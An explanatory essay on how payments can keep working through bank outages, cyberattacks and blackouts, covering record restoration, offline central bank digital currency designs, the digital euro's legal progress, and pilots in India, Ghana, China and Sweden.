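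Operators may also hesitate to switch to a backup system. On 20 October 2014 the Bank of England's RTGS system stopped for about nine hours, which delayed house purchases across Britain. The Bank had a separate backup provided by SWIFT, the international payment messaging company, but chose to repair the main system. This can be reasonable, because moving to a simpler system takes time and moving back carries its own risks. But a backup that staff are reluctant to use gives less protection than it appears to. Regular practice with real payments would help, though it would cause some small disruptions.

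If settlement is down for a day or two, banks can also keep crediting customers and settle later, as they do overnight with card payments. This means they are making unplanned loans to each other, which they will probably do only while they trust each other's records.

### Restoring the records

People can use cash and offline cards to keep paying for a while after an attack on a bank's records, but someone still has to work out what everyone owns. Continuous copying can spread the damage to the backup, so banks also need older copies that an intruder inside the network can't reach or change.

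American banks set up Sheltered Harbor, a scheme for backing up customers' account data. Each night a participating bank saves this data in a standard format, encrypts it and stores it apart from its ordinary systems. Because the format is standard, another institution could load the data and give customers access to their money if the bank's own computers could not be repaired quickly.

A nightly copy is out of date by morning. The bank has to bring each account forward:

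balance now = last sound balance + money received since − money paid since

Suppose an account held 2,000 euros at midnight. The owner received 1,500 in wages at nine and spent 30 on groceries at ten, and the attack came at noon. The midnight copy shows 2,000, but the correct balance is 3,470. The bank can find the missing payments in the records of the employer's bank and the card network, unless the attackers damaged those too.

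The older a bank's last sound backup, the more payments it has to check when it restores its records. A bank that handles two million payments a day has two million to check if it finds the damage within a day. If attackers have been altering balances for 20 days, it has 40 million to check, and it must first establish when the damage began. Detecting changes early may therefore help more than keeping another set of copies.

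Finland passed a law in 2022 to set up emergency accounts, run by its Financial Stability Authority, so that customers could still make everyday payments if their bank stopped working. Denmark's planned emergency reserve bank appears to have a similar purpose. A country without such a system could let people draw a small fixed sum against their last known balance. Popular lost little on its $100 IOUs in Puerto Rico, but it offered them at only a couple of branches, where staff could see the customer's card. Nobody knows how large the losses would be if millions of people could claim the money by phone during an attack.

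Moving a bank's records to safety can take weeks. In 2022 Ukraine's largest bank, PrivatBank, took about 45 days to move its data and applications from computer centres in Ukraine to Amazon's cloud abroad. Observers considered this fast, and the records were still intact.

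## Can central bank digital money work offline, and would it have helped?

When a shop accepts a card offline, it hands over the groceries and collects the money later. Many central banks want something closer to a banknote, a digital payment that is complete as soon as two phones touch. It would use a central bank digital currency (CBDC), which is digital money that is a direct claim on the central bank. In a survey for the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Polaris* handbook (2023), 49% of central banks called offline CBDC payments vital and another 49% called them advantageous. But the *Project Polaris* design guide, published five months later, warns that some of the trade-offs in building them "cannot be solved easily" and that no single design suits every country.

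### Thirty euros from chip to chip

To buy her 30 euros of groceries this way, the customer in Madrid first has to load money onto her phone while it is online. If she loads 100 euros, her bank takes 100 euros off her deposit and gives up 100 euros of its reserves, and the central bank issues 100 euros of digital money to a secure element in her phone. The secure element is a tamper-resistant chip that shuts out both the phone's other software and its owner. For the bank, loading is much like a cash machine withdrawal.

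At the checkout, the customer holds her phone against the shop's device. The two chips exchange certificates, which are digitally signed statements that a chip is genuine, and each checks the signature and expiry date on the other's certificate. The customer approves the payment, perhaps with a PIN. Her chip deducts 30 euros and sends a signed message that transfers the money. The shop's chip checks the signature, confirms that it has not already accepted the message, and adds 30 euros.

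Her chip should deduct the 30 euros before the shop's chip adds them. In the reverse order, an interruption could leave the money in both places, and some people would soon learn to interrupt payments on purpose. Even in the right order, if she pulls her phone away halfway through, the money may have left her chip without reaching the shop's, so the devices need a way to resume the transfer.

When a device reconnects, it can renew its certificate, and its owner can load more money or move some back to a bank account. In designs that keep enough information, the central system also checks whether the same money has been returned twice.

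Designs differ in what happens before that. *Balancing Compliance and Privacy in Offline CBDC Transactions* (2025) describes three types, following a BIS classification. In a fully offline system, the shop can spend the 30 euros immediately and no device ever has to reconnect. An intermittently offline system also allows immediate spending, but devices have to reconnect from time to time. In a staged system, the payment settles only when a device goes online, so the shop has to wait to spend the money, as it does with an offline card payment.

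### Why nobody can check for a copy

Digital money is a string of bits, so anyone who can read it can copy it. Online, this does no harm because a central ledger shows whether the money has already been spent. Offline, a cheat can pay both a baker and a butcher with copies of the same 30 euros. Both see a valid signature. They could discover the double-spending only by comparing records, which they can't do without a connection.

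The devices therefore have to prevent double spending themselves. *On the Operational Resilience of CBDC* (2025) argues that the recipient's wallet must reject any attempt to spend money twice, and that trust rests on tamper-resistant hardware and the rules the wallets share. But the public holds this hardware, and some people will attack it. A chip gives off faint electromagnetic signals while it works, which can help an attacker work out its secrets. Someone who broke the security of a single chip could send counterfeit money to an accomplice's phone.

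*Perspectives on Objectives and Design Principles in Offline Payments* (2025), a review of recent designs, accepts that no secure element gives complete protection. Caps and forced reconnection are meant to limit the damage. A broken wallet will ignore its own limits, so the honest wallet on the other side has to enforce them. If it does, the loss from one stolen key is at most

loss = p × n × T

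where p is the largest payment that honest wallets will accept, n the number of payments the thief can make in a day, and T the number of days until the stolen certificate expires.

With a cap of 50 euros per payment, 20 payments a day and a certificate that lasts seven days, the thief can steal up to 7,000 euros, which is tolerable. But a gang could copy the key to 100 phones and send people to different towns, which would raise the loss to as much as 700,000 euros. Each shop would see a certificate that looked genuine and would not know about the payments at other shops.

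A certificate that expires sooner reduces the loss, but it also reduces how long honest users can keep paying offline. With a seven-day certificate, people in Puerto Rico who had found no connection within a week of the hurricane would have lost the use of their wallets. An expired certificate can also stop payments even without a disaster. In January 2022, one brought down the whole system of DCash, the Eastern Caribbean's digital currency, for about two months.

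A second line of defence is to catch the cheat afterwards. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2026), a survey of possible designs, separates those that prevent double-spending from those that detect and punish it, and finds that some do both. Detection can work without exposing honest users if each payment carries a tag. A common form is

tag = N + r × c

where N is a number that identifies the payer, r a secret number attached to that piece of money, and c a random number from the recipient's device. One tag does not reveal N, because any N fits some value of r. But if the payer spends the same money twice, the central bank receives two tags, t₁ and t₂, and can solve for N:

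N = (t₁ × c₂ − t₂ × c₁) ÷ (c₂ − c₁)

Suppose N is 7 and r is 3. The baker's device picks 2 and receives the tag 13, while the butcher's picks 5 and receives 22. The central bank calculates (13 × 5 − 22 × 2) ÷ (5 − 2), which is 7, and this identifies the cheat. Real systems use enormous numbers, so nobody can try them all.

The cheat can be identified only after both the baker and the butcher go online. By then the cheat may have left the country, or the registered identity may be someone else's. Somebody has to cover the loss in the meantime, which is why the 2026 survey recommends limits on holding or spending even where cheats can be identified.

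### What honest users give up

The more private the payments, the harder it is to notice counterfeits. Suppose people have loaded 10 billion euros onto their phones and moved 7 billion back to their bank accounts. The central bank then expects 3 billion to be in wallets. If criminals create 100 million and deposit it, the expected figure falls to 2.9 billion, which looks normal. Tags or serial numbers would let the central bank spot the duplicates, but each payment would then leave some evidence. *Systematization of Knowledge* lists as an unsolved problem that a double-spend can expose the identities of honest users.

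Long chains of payments cause a different problem. If the grocer pays a farmer with the customer's 30 euros and the farmer pays a mechanic, the mechanic's phone may need proof that every earlier payment was valid, so the message grows with each step. Suppose each step adds two kilobytes and two touching phones exchange 20 kilobytes a second. After 50 steps, the proof alone takes five seconds to send, which would slow a queue. *Perspectives on Objectives and Design Principles in Offline Payments* describes PayOff, a design by Beer and colleagues in which wallets use zero-knowledge proofs to show that they have updated a balance correctly without revealing it. Users can make several payments before they reconnect, but they then have to collect new signatures from the central system for their offline transactions.

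A designer can avoid long chains of offline payments by making every recipient go online before spending the money, but then the grocer would be no better off than with a stored card payment.

A lost phone is harder to deal with fairly. If the money exists only on the chip, losing the phone is like losing a wallet full of notes. The bank could refund the customer, but if payments are private, it knows only how much was loaded. If someone loads 200 euros, spends 150 and reports the phone missing, a 200-euro refund leaves them 150 euros better off at the public's expense. To refund the right amount, the bank needs a record of what the phone spent, and it has to wait until that record is complete.

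### How the digital euro would do it

The most advanced large plan is the digital euro. In the ECB's *Progress on the preparation phase of a digital euro*, from October 2025, offline money takes the form of cryptographic tokens that pass between two nearby phones or cards. No online system takes part. The ECB is considering three kinds of chip:

- embedded secure elements, which manufacturers add to the phone as separate chips
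- secure areas built into the phone's other hardware
- eSIMs, the built-in chips that have begun to replace plastic SIM cards

It expects eSIMs to spread fastest, but they need standards that keep the money safe when the owner changes mobile company. It has ruled out trusted execution environments, which are protected parts of a phone's main processor, because they are open to physical attack. It is studying battery-powered cards for people without smartphones.

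Giesecke+Devrient, which helped run the OMFIF survey on payment outages, came first in the tender for the offline system. The agreement does not yet commit the ECB to spend anything.

The proposed privacy rules are close to those for cash machines. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation on the establishment of the digital euro* (2025), the member states' negotiating position, would bar anyone from keeping data on offline payments. Banks would record only the amount a customer loaded or unloaded, the time, the account and the device.

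Such privacy makes governments want limits. The European Commission would cap offline payments and holdings, but the caps would have to be high enough to let people buy necessities for at least 72 hours. A country could ask for a lower payment cap if it could show a particular risk of money laundering. According to the Council of the EU's *Presidency discussion note on offline transaction limits* (2025), a payment between residents of two countries would have to stay within both countries' limits. If Spain's limit were 300 euros, a Spanish resident could still pay no more than 200 euros to someone whose country allowed 200, and would presumably learn this when trying to pay.

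The Commission could also raise the caps in an emergency, for up to three months at a time. It would have 48 hours to decide after a country asked, and Spain's blackout lasted much less than that. A higher cap is also little use to people who cannot go online to load more money, and a phone without a connection may not receive the new cap.

### Where the law stands

As of early December 2026, neither the digital euro nor the law for it existed. The Council formally adopted its position on the law on 19 December 2025, according to the Bundesbank's *The digital euro* (2026). The European Parliament's economic committee agreed its position in June 2026. Far-right parties then forced a vote of the whole Parliament, which on 9 July approved the start of talks, according to trend.at's *EU-Parlament für Verhandlungen über digitalen Euro bereit* (2026).

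The two sides have since begun negotiating a final text. On 10 November Piero Cipollone, who leads the project on the ECB's board, urged them to finish by the end of the year (EconoTimes' *ECB Urges EU Lawmakers to Complete Euro Cash and Digital Euro Rules* (2026)). The ECB has also said that the early departure of its president, Christine Lagarde, will not delay the project (Euronews' *Lagarde's early exit will not delay the digital euro, ECB says* (2026)).

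Offline payment is one of the less disputed parts of the digital euro. Some politicians even wanted an offline-only version, partly for privacy, but the Council rejected this and wants both online and offline versions available from the first day, the trade site Ledger Insights reports. It also reports that 44% of central banks in the Polaris survey thought offline payments should be more private.

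A digital euro pilot is due to start in the second half of 2027. The Brussels Times' *EU edges closer to digital euro with 2027 pilot plans revealed* (2026) reports that staff of the ECB and 19 national central banks will pay with a "beta digital euro", working with 36 payment companies and some merchants. The beta will not be legal tender, so no shop will have to accept it.

The ECB aims to be ready to issue the digital euro during 2029. Under the Council's text, it would have to announce the issue date at least two years ahead. To start by the end of 2029, it would therefore have to announce it by the end of 2027, when it would have at most six months of results from the pilot.

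### What other countries' pilots found

India has the largest of these trials outside China. Its central bank began a retail pilot of the digital rupee in December 2022. A year later, payments passed a million a day when several banks paid staff benefits in digital rupees. By June 2024, they had fallen to about 100,000 a day, which shows how much use depended on institutions promoting the currency. In March 2025, there were about six million users and 10.2 billion digital rupees in circulation, or about 1,700 rupees ($20) per user. The total was about 0.03% of the value of India's banknotes. India introduced an offline version in October 2025.

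Ghana tested offline payments with its central bank digital currency in 2022 in Sefwi Asafo, a community with poor network coverage. People paid with smart cards as well as phones, using technology from Giesecke+Devrient. The test showed that the cards could work there, but it was far too small to show how much money people would keep on them or how criminals would attack them if millions were in circulation. When attackers disrupted Ghana's banks in November 2026, the central bank did not include the digital currency among the alternatives it recommended.

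China has gone furthest in making central bank digital money work offline. Some digital yuan wallets are chips on cards or in phone SIMs, and certain phones can pay without a connection, even when the battery is flat. By November 2025, people and firms had made about 3.5 billion digital yuan payments worth 16.7 trillion yuan. These totals do not count offline payments separately, so they do not show how well offline payment works.

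Since January 2026, China has also treated digital yuan balances in wallets run by commercial banks as liabilities of those banks, and the balances earn interest. The interest makes the digital yuan more attractive to hold, but it is now closer to a deposit than to a banknote. If the bank running a wallet got into trouble, a shopkeeper would have to consider whether it could honour the balance.

Sweden tested an e-krona from 2020 to 2023 in a closed technical environment, without real money. The last phase focused on offline payments by card and phone, which worked in the tests. The Riksbank nevertheless gave Swedes offline cards first, and there has been no political decision to issue an e-krona.

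None of these systems has yet had to handle a country's retail payments during a large outage. The pilots therefore support little more than the claim that two chips can exchange money without a network.

### How long would a full wallet last?

A household that spends 40 euros a day and has a single wallet with a 500-euro cap could keep paying for about 12 days if the wallet were full when the network failed. If the wallet held 50 euros, which is two and a half times the average Indian balance, the money would last about one day. For this household, the balance on the day of the failure matters much more than the cap, which gets most of the political attention.

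The shop has the opposite problem, because it needs room in its wallet for incoming payments. If each customer spends 25 euros, an empty wallet with the same 500-euro cap is full after 20 sales, or two hours at ten customers an hour. To trade for three ten-hour days at that rate, the shop would need room for 7,500 euros.

A sensible design would therefore treat shops differently, and the Council's text does. It allows the ECB to set a holding limit of zero for firms. They could still collect digital euros during the day but would move them to an ordinary bank account in the evening. If the bank account was not working, they could keep the money for longer.

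This exception would solve the problem of the 20 sales if it also applied to money on an offline device. The text refers to incoming digital euro payments in general, but it also bars offline limits from exceeding the ordinary holding limits, which could be zero for a firm. It would help if the negotiators clarified which rule applies when a shop has no connection.

The shop would also want to spend the money it takes in. Like the wage notes in Ireland, offline digital euros could circulate between employers, workers and shops, as long as the caps allowed the payments. A worker with 50 euros left in a wallet capped at 500 could accept a weekly wage of 400 euros but not a monthly wage of 1,600. If employers could not pay wages offline, the money would pile up in the shops, and customers would run out after the 12 days or the one day.

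### Would people have loaded their phones?

In a survey for the ECB, 66% of people with an opinion said they were likely to try a digital euro. About a third would put money into a digital euro account in advance, another third would link the account to their bank and draw money only when they paid, and the rest would do both. Linking is convenient but needs a connection, so anyone who relied on it would have no digital euros to spend in a blackout.

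These answers allow a rough calculation. Suppose that 66% of people really do have the digital euro and two-thirds of those keep money in it. Suppose also that half of this group has moved some onto the offline chip, that 80% of their phones are charged, and that 80% of shops can accept it. Then

0.66 × 0.67 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.14

so an attempted purchase would succeed about 14% of the time. Only the first two figures come from the survey, and people are more willing to try things in surveys than in life. From noon on the day of the blackout, Spanish card payments were 417 million euros lower than usual. If offline digital euros had rescued 14% of that, they would have saved 58 million euros of sales. Even this is generous, since many of the shops had shut.

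An automatic top-up would make people much more likely to have offline money when they need it. The phone could refill its offline wallet to, say, 100 euros every time it went online. Whether the app does this by default may be the most important decision about the offline digital euro. Japan's rail cards, such as Suica, suggest that people are happy to keep money on a chip if they use it every day.

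Shops would be legally required to accept it, with some exceptions, such as firms that take only cash or have a broken device. The Council's text treats a power cut as a good reason to refuse an online payment but not an offline one. The shop would still need its own chip to receive the money, and perhaps a spare battery, and someone would have to test the equipment before an emergency.

### A loaded wallet in five kinds of failure

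If all this goes well and a family has a few hundred euros on its phones, how much the money helps depends on what has failed.

| Failure | Past case | What a loaded wallet would do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks closed, books sound | Ireland, 1970 | Pay for shopping and perhaps weekly wages | Nobody can load more for months |
| Accounts frozen | Cyprus, 2013; Greece, 2015 | Keep its full value and stay spendable | The government would probably limit loading |
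| No power or network | Spain, 2025; Canada, 2022 | Pay between charged devices | Flat batteries, and tills that need power |
| Records damaged | RBS, 2012, by accident | Pay whatever the bank's books show | No help if attackers break the wallets themselves |
| Notes run short | India, 2016; Nigeria, 2023 | Replace notes without printing any | People without a suitable phone or card |

Offline digital money would help most when the network fails but the power stays on. In Canada, a shop could have taken offline payments all day while Interac was down. Offline money would have helped less in Spain's blackout, because tills and scales failed too. After a week without power, as in Puerto Rico, many phones would also have been dead, and the battery-powered cards that the ECB is studying would be more useful than any app.

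In a freeze, a government that limited cash withdrawals would almost certainly also limit how much digital money people could load onto their phones. When a Greek took 60 euros from a cash machine in 2015, the bank lost 60 euros of cash. If the customer had loaded 60 euros onto a phone instead, the bank would have lost 60 euros of reserves, and the customer would not have had to queue. The limit on withdrawals would achieve very little if loading remained unlimited.

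A cap on holdings would slow such a run but not stop it. If all 11 million Greeks had filled a wallet to 3,000 euros, they would have moved 33 billion euros, about two-thirds of what they withdrew in the first half of 2015. With a cap of 500 euros, they would have moved 5.5 billion. The ECB simulated a rush out of bank deposits with caps in this range and found the effects manageable. Even with 3,000 euros per person, only 13 of 2,025 banks would have fallen to the regulatory minimum for liquid assets. This result is reassuring for the euro area as a whole, but less so for a country whose banks bear most of the run.

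The Council's text would let the ECB limit how fast people convert other money into digital euros, but these limits should not replace the usual tools for a failing bank, such as a moratorium, which temporarily stops its payments. A customer would notice little difference between the two, because a bank barred from paying out would also be barred from loading digital euros onto a phone.

Offline digital euros loaded before the freeze would have been a claim on the central bank, so a levy on bank deposits would not have affected them. Cypriot suppliers who turned down cheques and bank money would have had good reason to accept digital euros. But shops with a holding limit of zero would have had to deposit their takings in the bank every evening, or as soon as it reopened. Although a strict limit on firms' holdings protects banks in normal times, it would remove much of the offline digital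 euro's appeal to shops in a banking crisis.

When attackers have damaged a bank's records, the online digital euro may be more useful than the offline one. The Eurosystem (the ECB and the euro area's national central banks) would keep the central ledger in three regions of Europe, and banks would store a separate copy of the information that links customers to their holdings. If a bank lost that link, a customer could prove their identity to another bank and recover the money there. In a wider emergency, governments could direct customers to a substitute provider, but this would work only for people who had agreed in advance to share the information. These measures would protect only digital euros, up to the cap, and not ordinary deposits.

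The offline wallet would help with shopping in the meantime, unless attackers targeted the wallet itself. Millions of phones could share one kind of chip, and a flaw in it would affect them all. If attackers claimed to have broken the chip and showed a convincing video, shops would have to decide whether to accept money that might be counterfeit. Some might refuse it, as shops in Gaza refused worn notes. The central bank could not easily warn or update devices that were offline.

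Nigeria's digital currency, the eNaira, did little to make up for the country's shortage of notes, even though a central bank can issue digital money without a printing press. The central bank had launched it in October 2021, more than a year before cash ran out. The number of wallets grew 12-fold to about 13 million by March 2023, but payments through them that year had come to only about 22 billion naira, while the value of notes in circulation had fallen by 2.3 trillion. The eNaira needed a network connection, and few people had used it before the shortage.

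### Why not cash or offline cards?

Cards have the advantage that Sweden already has them and customers do not have to load them first. The digital euro would cost the Eurosystem about 1.3 billion euros to develop and 320 million a year to run, and the ECB estimates that it would cost banks another 4 to 5.8 billion. These figures cover the whole project, and the offline part's share is unknown. Still, a government concerned only with outages could buy many generators and offline terminals with that money.

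Supporters of the digital euro can reply that a shop has to wait for the money from an offline card payment but would receive offline digital euros immediately. Offline digital euros would also work between neighbours, who are unlikely to own a card terminal, and for people whose bank will not let them overdraw. Europe would also depend less on Visa and Mastercard.

Cash does all of this already. It needs no battery or certificate, a stranger can check it by eye, and a flaw in one brand of chip cannot affect it. The main objection to relying on cash is that fewer businesses take it. According to the ECB, the share of companies that do not accept cash tripled in three years to 12%. People also have to remember to keep notes at home, while a phone that tops up its own balance is always ready.

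An offline digital euro could compete with cash. If people trusted their phones and stopped keeping notes at home, a single fault could leave them with less protection than before. The Council wants the digital euro to complement cash, and the EU is negotiating a law on accepting cash alongside it. People still might not keep both, since most do not plan for outages at all.

If an attack or a blackout disrupts payments before 2029, Europeans will be able to pay with banknotes and, in a few countries, with cards that work offline.
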